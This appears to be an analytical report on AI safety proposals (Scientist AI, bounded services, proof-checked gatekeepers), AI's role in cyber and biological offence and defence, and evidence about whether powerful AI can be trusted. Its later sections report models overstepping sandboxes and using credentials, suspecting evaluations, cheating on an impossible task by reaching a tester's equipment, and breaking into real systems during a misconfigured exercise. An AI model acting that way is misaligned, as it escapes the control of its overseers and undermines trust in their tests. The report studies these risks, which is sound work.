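A system that only makes predictions can still have an incentive to change the world. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI* of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. The player can be sure of being right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. An AI trained on whether its forecasts came true could learn to do the same, for instance by forecasting a bank's collapse and so causing a run on it.

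The 2026 paper's remedy is consequence-invariant training. Developers fix the data in advance and train the Predictor only to match the probabilities that those data support. They must never reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor based on the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. If a forecast affects the world, developers may include the results in a later model's data as ordinary observations. The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, which it must do to serve as a guardrail.

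Bengio and colleagues also express this as a symmetry. For example, suppose a counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time, and the Predictor's forecasts slightly change the odds of each move. If the data give no reason to treat left and right differently, a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat them as mirror images. It cannot steer the counter to +5 from both sides, because that would favour +5 over −5. It could still steer the counter to zero, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore rules out many hidden goals but not all, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many real-world goals it would exclude.

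The symmetry has to hold only for the training process, not for the finished Predictor, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors. Some of those errors might, by accident, amount to a dangerous bias.

### What the theorem proves

The paper's main theorem concerns how likely such an accident is. The designers choose a harmful event, such as the AI's escape from human control. The guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the odds of this event by more than a set factor, compared with giving no answer. Because the limit is a ratio of odds, a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts the same as a rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the odds of the event too much overall, even with the guardrail in place.

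Now sort all the possible Predictors into bands, so that those in each band fit the training target about equally well. The theorem uses two quantities:

- *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks' settings are random.
- *C* is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band.

The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. This is because, at any point in training, the dangerous share of each band is at most *C* × *R*, and the overall share is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher.

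If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion, the limit would be 100 per cent and the theorem would be useless. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice, so the case for safety depends on their reasons for expecting both to be small.

They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail monitors a chatbot that could gradually damage its users' mental health. For 100 users to be harmed, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

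Bengio and colleagues use this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so tiny because it treats the mistakes as independent. If one Predictor in 100 had a blind spot for a certain style of manipulation, that single flaw could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the dangerous share would be 1 per cent. Such blind spots seem quite likely in neural networks, which tend to make related errors on related inputs. Bengio and colleagues accept that the argument weakens if harmful errors coincide with common kinds of error.

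They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by coincidence. This is a good reason to think that training won't search for dangerous Predictors, but it is weaker evidence that training won't happen to land on one, because networks that learn quickly or fit the data neatly might share a dangerous flaw.

Even a perfect Predictor might not be safe enough. The theorem measures danger by the probabilities that the data support, so a perfect Predictor would miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose the guardrail allows 1,000 answers, each of which raises the odds of a disaster by 1 per cent. If the effects multiply, the odds rise by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore require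 a separate demonstration that the guardrail is adequate over the whole period of use.

The analysis also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. When silence is itself risky, the threshold needs a separate analysis, which the paper does not provide. This limitation matters more for protective AI than for most uses, because silence is nearly always risky for an AI whose job is to stop a pandemic or an attack.

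A network might also contain knowledge that never appears in its answers, or even a hidden process with its own goal. The Explainer is meant to expose the system's reasoning, because its explanations must be in ordinary language and must improve the Predictor's accuracy. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is only a partial solution, since some internal knowledge may be impossible to put into words. They reply that a hidden process would still have to produce a long series of coordinated errors to do harm, so their argument again depends on *R* and *C*.

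### The lack of experiments

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and nobody has shown that a Scientist AI works at scale. Be Giant's admiring November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI.

LawZero's list of research includes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one of several sentences, either by blanking out part of the activity or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers also blank out part of a model's activity during training, so a model might be able to tell from this that it is being trained. The result gives another reason to worry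 about ordinary models that behave well only under observation, but it doesn't test the proposed alternative of an AI that predicts but does not act.

Bengio and colleagues suggest ways to test their assumptions. Researchers could ask a Predictor whether a claim is true and, separately, whether a certain person would make it, and check that the two answers differ when they should. They could also train many Predictors from different random starting points and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because a search could easily miss Predictors that are rare but still dangerous.

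### Many bounded services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed a different way to avoid building a dangerous agent. He argued that people could get everything they want from superintelligence by using many AI services, each with a bounded task, limited resources and a deadline. For a pandemic, one service might read genetic sequences, another might design vaccines and a third might plan the trials. People would decide what to do at each stage. Some services would improve the others, so progress could be very fast without any single AI rewriting itself.

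Scientist AI avoids goals, while Drexler's services can have goals as long as these are small. A delivery-planning service may search hard for a good route, but taking over the world would not help with a job that ends in twenty minutes. To catch errors and deception, developers could have services with different training check one another's work.

The plan needs no new kind of training, and people already use software in much this way, but no theorem supports it. A group of harmless parts can form a harmful whole, especially if one service's job is to direct the others, and the checks fail if the services cooperate against their operators. The agents Bengio described in September 2026 had coordinated without anyone asking them to, so it is unwise to assume that separate AIs will not coordinate. Drexler did not claim that nobody would build general agents, but AI companies have since moved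 strongly towards them.

### A gatekeeper that requires proof

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, began with a more mathematical plan. Its designer, David Dalrymple, set out the general approach with Bengio and others in the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how some part of the world responds to actions. A safety specification states what must not happen. A verifier checks a proof that a proposed action, or a whole control program, meets the specification in the model. The gatekeeper blocks any action or program that lacks such a proof.

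For an electricity grid, the model would describe the power stations, the lines and the ways they can fail. The specification might require the chance of a national blackout to stay below one in 10,000 a year. An AI far cleverer than its operators could then design the control program, and the operators would have to trust only the model, the specification and the fairly simple program that checks the proof.

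This is a stronger guarantee than a Scientist AI can give, because a Scientist AI's probabilities come from a neural network that may be wrong about any particular action. But the proof holds only for the model. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important, such as a message that persuades an engineer to disable a safety switch, the real risk may be about 1 per cent, a hundred times what the proof allows. Proofs work best for software, since a program is already a mathematical object, and fairly well for equipment that engineers understand.

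The director's system has harder jobs. Nobody has a mathematical model of the human immune system detailed enough to prove a new vaccine is safe. A model for fighting a hostile AI would have to cover whatever that AI might invent. Dalrymple and his co-authors hoped AI would help people build much better models, and a Scientist AI could do some of that work. For now, a gatekeeper could plausibly make ordinary infrastructure safer, but there is little reason to expect one that could approve the actions of a general protective AI.

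### Whether a predictor stays a predictor

The dispute over whether useful AI can avoid being an agent is older than any of these designs. In 2012 Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like an online map, which shows the best route and leaves the driving to the user. The essayist Gwern Branwen answered in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argued that a company that lets its AI act directly will beat one that doesn't, because a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. Branwen also argued that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem.

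Bengio and colleagues accept that useful systems often need to search for information and run programs. They would have separate software do this, with goals that people could read and audit, while the Predictor still only estimated probabilities. The results would make the Predictor's current answer more accurate, but would never be used to train it to influence the world. This is a reasonable answer to Branwen's point about learning, though it gives up some of what agents gain from trial and error. It answers his economic point less well, because the audited software may still be slower and more expensive than an unrestricted agent.

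In 2025 Bengio and colleagues conceded that a user could also turn a predictor into part of an agent, deliberately or by accident. The user asks the predictor what an agent with a certain goal would do next, has a program carry out the answer, includes the result in the next question and repeats. The loop as a whole then pursues that goal, even though the predictor never has a goal of its own. They add that merely asking for plans could bring back the danger from power-seeking.

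Their reply is to have another copy of the Scientist AI check each answer before releasing it. This helps if the person building the loop wants to be safe, but someone who doesn't can leave the check out. They also say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, or the agent may find ways around it. To guard a protective superintelligence, the director would therefore need a predictor about as capable as the superintelligence, and anyone who stole it could turn it into another agent.

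### Misuse, delay and rivals

People could still misuse an AI that has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues list bioweapons, explosives and political propaganda among the things a Scientist AI could help people make. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suspect that less agentic AI is easier to misuse, and this concern applies fully to a Scientist AI.

Only the guardrail could refuse a harmful request. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. The system then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would lead to serious harm, so it withholds the answer. That would stop an ordinary user, but a government that held the whole system could change the threshold for withholding answers or remove the guardrail. The 2026 theorem explicitly excludes deliberate misuse of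 an honest Predictor. In the formula for total risk, these designs could greatly reduce *m* while leaving *u*, the chance of catastrophic misuse, roughly unchanged.

Time is another difficulty. Training a Scientist AI from scratch would require new data, a new training method and probably a great deal of computing power, while companies are already selling capable agents. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed starting with a guardrail made from an existing model, so that something would be ready if dangerous agents arrived early. But an existing model has already learned to imitate people, which is one of the faults the full design is supposed to avoid, so the case for this guardrail's safety is weaker.

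Rivals don't have to adopt any of these designs. If the director uses a Scientist AI as a guardrail but a careless rival builds an unrestricted agent, the guardrail will not monitor or block that agent's actions. Bengio and colleagues say that technical solutions alone can't deal with the risks, and call for laws, regulation and international treaties. A working Scientist AI might make those easier to negotiate. Governments that could get new medicines and scientific discoveries from a predictor would give up less by banning the most dangerous agents, though they would still lose any military advantage those agents offered.

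## Tests of whether weaker AI and ordinary defences are enough

A careless rival's unrestricted agent would do less harm if it had fewer easy targets. Repaired software, vaccine stockpiles and clean indoor air protect people regardless of who built the AI behind an attack, and they don't add the risk of an AI seizing power. If defences like these, perhaps with help from fairly weak AI, are enough to prevent catastrophe, then a powerful AI isn't needed.

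### Building defences first

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up the technologies that make defence easier, rather than technology in general. Buterin's examples included air filters, vaccines and secure software. Part of the reason was political. People who can defend themselves have less need to accept a powerful ruler, or surveillance like that in Bostrom's vulnerable world, in exchange for protection. Buterin therefore preferred defences that many people could own and run to ones that a single government or company would control.

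Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a related case for societal resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that doesn't depend on aligning every model or keeping models out of the wrong hands. They call resilience the most neglected defence. The idea does have money behind it, since the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to it by September, according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

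Kapoor and colleagues also think that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. This is a problem for their own proposal, because a hospital that takes three years to adopt a new AI tool may take just as long to replace its insecure computers, while a criminal gang doesn't have to go through a formal purchasing process. Bengio and colleagues add that work on defensive AI may also speed up attacks. For example, thieves can use an AI that finds software flaws for engineers to repair.

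### How the balance changes as both sides invest

AI makes both attackers and defenders more productive, so it matters how the offence-defence balance shifts when both improve. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that in some kinds of conflict, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

One of their examples is the search for software flaws. Imagine a program with 20 flaws, where attackers and defenders each have a chance *p* of finding any given one. Attackers can use a flaw if they have found it and the defenders haven't, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*). If all the searches are independent, the chance that attackers have at least one way in is

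1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))²⁰

When both sides search badly and *p* is 1 per cent, this chance is 18 per cent. It rises to 99.7 per cent when *p* is 50 per cent. It then falls to 18 per cent when *p* is 99 per cent and 2 per cent when *p* is 99.9 per cent, because the defenders have found nearly everything. Better AI could therefore eventually make software much safer, after a dangerous period.

But defenders also have to install the repairs. If they find 99 per cent of the flaws but install only 80 per cent of the repairs before the attackers arrive, the attackers' chance of a way in is 99 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if all the repairs are installed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps companies only if they invest in defence.

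Some technologies may never reach the stage that favours defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found a great deal of variation between technologies, with missiles probably favouring attack. The same paper suggests that even an AI that is very good at predicting protein shapes might not find a cure for a poison designed by a somewhat weaker AI.

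The relative speed of attack and detection also matters. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past a series of defences before anyone detects them. In a simple version, if detection and attack are equally fast, each defence catches half of the attackers who reach it. With ten independent defences, one attack in 1,024 succeeds. If detection becomes twice as fast, each defence lets through a third, and about one attack in 59,000 succeeds. Defenders can gain this advantage by slowing attacks down, for example by requiring a person's approval for risky actions or limiting how fast data can leave the network. The figures are optimistic because one stolen administrator's password may get an attacker past several defences at once.

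### Attacks on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI attackers on simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from a much harder range, in which the designers had not planted a way in.

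Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's administrators have a dedicated secure computer, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the computers automatically looks for attacks. Each AI agent started on a machine that could reach the network, but the agent had no password for the network. Without being told how, it had to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research division, which would give it control of the division's Windows computers.

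*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The agents formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen agents do in its earlier ranges.

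Several conditions helped the attackers, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what a thief with the model could do more than what an ordinary customer could.
- No person or AI responded to the attacks.
- The computers lacked the newest security updates, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation.
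- An error in setting up a router let the agents disguise their connections as internal ones. They could then reach protected computers without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside.

Other features may have made the task harder than a real attack. The network was small, with no real users to trick and none of the forgotten old equipment that most companies have. AISI also thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could have improved the agents' results.

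The most important limitation is probably that nobody was responding to the attacks in Zero Energy, so it did not test whether the model could evade detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives GPT-6 Astra an average score of 100 per cent for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 per cent for evading detection, up from 51 per cent. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's finding, because the two used different targets.

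Having defenders does not guarantee safety either. In an exercise by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, human attackers used the same methods against a government services body and a water company. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation disconnected the first infected machines within 20 minutes, while staff at the other missed the real alarms among thousands of false ones and never responded. CISA's team still took over the entire Windows network at both.

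### AI that repairs software

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Together the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average. The systems relied on AI much weaker than the models that beat Zero Energy, so their results are some of the best evidence that modest AI can do useful defensive work.

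Repairing flaws one at a time leaves the ones nobody has found. A formal proof can rule out a whole class of flaws by showing that a program behaves correctly on every input the proof covers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude models wrote machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs reuse. Such work used to be extremely slow, and the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Claude had to repair some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

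Although the proofs involve many libraries, their guarantees are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 particular test programs and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of computer. They show that those programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory. They don't rule out other weaknesses, such as poor passwords at a hospital that uses one of the libraries.

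The three projects measured different things:

| Project | Who used the AI | What counted as success | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Attackers | Control of part of a simulated network | Anyone responding to the attack |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Defenders | Finding and repairing flaws in programs | Attackers, and whether users install repairs |
| Proofs for 123 libraries | Defenders | Proving that certain programs can't crash | Passwords, network settings and people |

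Subtracting the defenders' successes from the attackers' makes no sense. Nobody gave the repaired programs to Zero Energy's designers, and the 43 repairs might not have blocked any of the routes the agents took. The agents benefited partly from a badly configured router, which no proof about a library would have fixed. The AI models also came from different periods.

A direct test of the need claim would set attackers against defenders on the same network, which none of these projects did. If competent staff using GPT-5.6 Sol could stop GPT-6.2 Astra, a weaker AI would be enough to defend against that kind of attack. If only defenders using GPT-6.2 Astra could stop it, the need claim would look much stronger. If even those defenders failed, a powerful defender would be of little use. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends tests with active defenders,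 partly because attackers may soon solve nearly all the tests that lack them.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side has the advantage, because the goal should be to help defenders either way. That is good advice for a company choosing what to repair next, but the director needs to know which side would win.

### What AI adds to a biological attack

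In biology, researchers have mostly measured how much AI helps people who might do harm. The results are more relevant to how many people could mount an attack (the spread claim) than to whether anyone could stop one.

The most realistic trial took place in the summer of 2025. Researchers led by the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Over several weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without. These percentages represent roughly four and five people, so the trial couldn't have detected a modest benefit from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

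Studies of written plans are less consistent. In 2024 OpenAI gave half of 100 participants access to GPT-4 and found only a small improvement, which could have been due to chance. A year later Anthropic reported that participants using its Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a planning task as those with only the internet. The laboratory trial may have been more reassuring because a good plan is of little use to somebody who can't carry it out. All of these trials used models that were at least a year old by December 2026, so they provide little evidence of what a novice could do with the best models at that date.

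### Defences against engineered diseases

Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests against known dangerous sequences. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that screening software often failed to recognise toxins that AI had redesigned, though the designs were tested only on a computer. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. This is encouraging because an ordinary defence caught up without superintelligence, but the researchers had warned the software's developers before any criminal tried the method.

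Screening also has to be universal. In an earlier exercise that the FBI approved, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 suppliers orders that careful checks should have stopped, and 36 filled them. Better algorithms would not have helped where a supplier didn't check properly. Software proofs can't close this gap either. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that nobody has a formal guarantee for any engineered system working in the physical world, so nobody has one that a DNA-making machine will never produce a dangerous pathogen.

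If an attack gets through, early detection gives defenders more time to respond. Suppose the number of infections doubles every three days. A monitoring system that detects an outbreak at 10,000 infections instead of a million gives about 20 extra days, because a hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings. That might be enough time to hand out masks a government had already stockpiled, but it would not be enough to develop a new vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccine to finish its trials took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and the international target for the next pandemic is 100 days.

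Masks and air cleaning are especially relevant to the need claim because they can work without anyone identifying the disease or being as intelligent as whoever designed it. A well-fitted N95 respirator blocks at least 95 per cent of test particles in the laboratory, but a public mask programme has a much smaller effect. In a trial in Bangladesh with about 340,000 adults, a campaign raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent and reduced symptomatic Covid-19 infections by about 9 per cent. Most of those masks were not respirators, and most people still wore none. People might take more care with a far deadlier disease, but researchers can't test that in advance.

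Air cleaning shows a similar gap between how equipment performs in tests and in use. In a room-sized test chamber, a type of ultraviolet lamp reduced live airborne bacteria by about 98 per cent. When researchers in Australia put germicidal lamps in nursing homes, they found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on their main measure, though a secondary analysis suggested a fall of about 12 per cent. The residents may have caught many of their infections in places without lamps.

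These defences are physically sound, and the main difficulty is getting them into use. Biology as a whole may still favour attackers. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that reached this conclusion and warned that AI might increase the attackers' advantage.

### How much time defenders have

Ordinary defences can probably stop many of the attacks that AI now makes easier. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Organisations could have removed them without any powerful AI. AISI used available models to look for security mistakes in a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones in two weeks.

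Defenders have to finish this work before dangerous abilities spread. Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models on short hacking tasks and about seven months behind on full network attacks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If the seven-month gap also applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, anyone will be able to download a model with comparable attack abilities by about June 2027. The gap may be longer, because AISI cautions that the measured gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the sudden improvements of 2026.

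KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that a software update can be ready to install within hours, and that after Zero Energy the NCSC told organisations to install updates that quickly and connect fewer systems to the internet. The number of fixes is daunting, with more than a thousand flaws repaired in Linux's core software in a single month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Replacing the old computers that control a power station or a water plant can take years, so seven months is far too short for such systems.

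Factories can make respirators for use in a biological attack within months, and governments can stockpile them before any particular threat exists, but fitting air-cleaning equipment in most schools, offices and trains would take many years. Until then, the misuse threat that weaker defences seem least likely to stop is the release, in many places at once, of a disease that spreads unnoticed through the air. A powerful AI might not do much better at first, because even a vaccine designed in an afternoon would need factories to make it and people to deliver it.

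### Defence against a runaway superintelligence

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people misusing AI that already exists. No test shows whether ordinary defences could contain a superintelligence acting against its makers, because none exists. Results from weaker systems don't extend very far, and may not hold even for the next model. Zero Energy defeated GPT-5.6 Sol every time but lost to GPT-6 Astra every time.

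Defending against a runaway superintelligence also differs from defending against people. Most criminals want money and fear arrest, and even a terrorist has only a few ideas and limited time. A runaway superintelligence could pursue many plans at once, copy itself to other computers and look for methods no person had thought of. Respirators would still block a virus it designed, but it might attack the electricity supply instead. Buterin has accepted that defensive technology might not be ready if superintelligence arrives soon, and has suggested also preparing a way to cut the world's computing power temporarily.

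It is therefore more plausible that we need a powerful AI to stop a runaway superintelligence than to stop most human attackers, though the case for needing one against superintelligence rests almost entirely on the arguments of Yudkowsky and Byrnes. A society with secure software and good biological defences would still be harder to attack by surprise. It might also be able to contain an AI that rebelled before it was strong enough to win.

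Adding more AI to those defences carries risks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an NCSC official's warning that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes someone else's computers, but a hospital whose AI wrongly disconnects its intensive care unit suffers the kind of disruption an attack would cause. To respond within minutes, the AI would need permission to disconnect systems without human approval.

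## Tests of whether a powerful AI can be trusted with defence

An AI with permission to disconnect computers on its own is acceptable only if it stays within its permissions. Researchers can test this in current models by giving a model access to something it is forbidden to use and seeing whether it uses it.

### A sharp fall in misbehaviour

Anthropic ran such a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment that an AI is supposed to stay inside). It counted the scenarios in which its Claude models used files from outside the sandbox, or credentials such as passwords. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and the new Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

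A fall that large within a few months suggests that developers can train most of this behaviour away. The remaining rate would still be too high for a defence AI with frequent opportunities to overstep. If it had a 3.1 per cent chance of overstepping on each of 50 independent occasions, the chance of at least one breach would be about 79 per cent. A deliberately weakened sandbox probably leads to more breaches than ordinary work does, so the real figure should be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

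Results from monitoring are more reassuring. For Mythos 5.1, the model between the two, Anthropic reported that it found problem behaviour in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. But that figure leaves out any problem behaviour the monitoring missed. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, so a newer model isn't necessarily better in every respect.

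### Models that suspect a test

The low rate for Mythos 5.2 could mean that the model has better aims, or that it recognises when it is being tested. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic found that the finished model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and said that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

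A rough calculation shows how much a test could miss. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of scenarios and misbehaves in 3.1 per cent of all scenarios. It might misbehave at that rate whether or not it suspects a test, or it might misbehave only when it doesn't suspect one, in about 78 per cent of those scenarios (0.04 × 0.78 ≈ 0.031). The overall rate is the same either way, but only the first kind of model would be even roughly as safe in real use as in the test. The 96 per cent comes from AISI and the 3.1 per cent from a different experiment in Anthropic's sandbox, so the calculation shows only what is possible.

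Opus 5.5 gives some reason to doubt the worse interpretation. It misbehaved about as rarely as Mythos 5.2 but voiced less suspicion of being tested, so suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. A model that always thought a test possible, without being sure of it, might also behave well everywhere, as drivers do on a road where any bend could hide a speed camera. But a defence AI in charge of a country's networks during an attack would have plenty of evidence that the situation was real.

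Researchers could compare how a model behaves in scenarios where it mentions a test with how it behaves in those where it doesn't. But if it mentions a test in 96 per cent of scenarios, only 4 in every 100 are left to compare with the rest, and even in those the model may have recognised the test without writing this down.

An AI can also cause harm if it mistakenly believes that a situation is only a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A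 later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

These models may have been doing an assigned exercise against the wrong target. Anthropic argued roughly this in a letter to Congress, blaming the configuration error rather than the models' goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company later backed away from the letter, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled the matter better. Even if Anthropic's original explanation is right, the same mistake would be a serious problem in a defence AI, which would train on simulated attacks and then have to recognise a real one.

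In other tests, models misbehaved without any such confusion about the target. AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible cybersecurity task. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own test equipment. This set off a security alert. AISI treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

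### Low risk because of limited ability

Developers combine such evidence into an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models is low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had previously called the risk "very low".

Part of Anthropic's argument is that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic gives four reasons, each worded more weakly than this conclusion. Its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with training designed to be adversarial and the particular training these models received each make it "somewhat unlikely".

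Four modest reasons can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. If a misaligned model had a one in five chance of passing each of four unrelated checks, it would pass all four about once in 600 times. But these reasons may share a weakness. A model that recognised tests could pass the current assessment, and earlier models could have passed theirs in the same way, so the experience with them would be weaker evidence than it seems. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

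The independent evaluator METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

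The review was fairly lightweight, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. A more thorough review might have found stronger safeguards or further problems.

Their reason for agreeing does not apply to protective AI. Roughly, an AI causes a catastrophe through misalignment if it has harmful aims, can carry them out and gets past the safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a current model has a 10 per cent chance of harmful aims, a 1 per cent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it has them, and a 50 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05 per cent. An AI strong enough to stop other people's dangerous AI might have an 80 per cent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, which would raise the risk to 4 per cent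 if the other figures stayed the same.

To bring the risk back to 0.05 per cent, the builders would have to reduce the chance of harmful aims from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and they would need tests that could tell those two figures apart. The safeguards would probably also work less well, because a more capable AI would be better at defeating them. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how more capable AI could weaken the audits and monitoring that people now rely on.

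Even current models' limits are getting harder to establish. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to show the limits of its abilities.

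### Models that learn to please their grader

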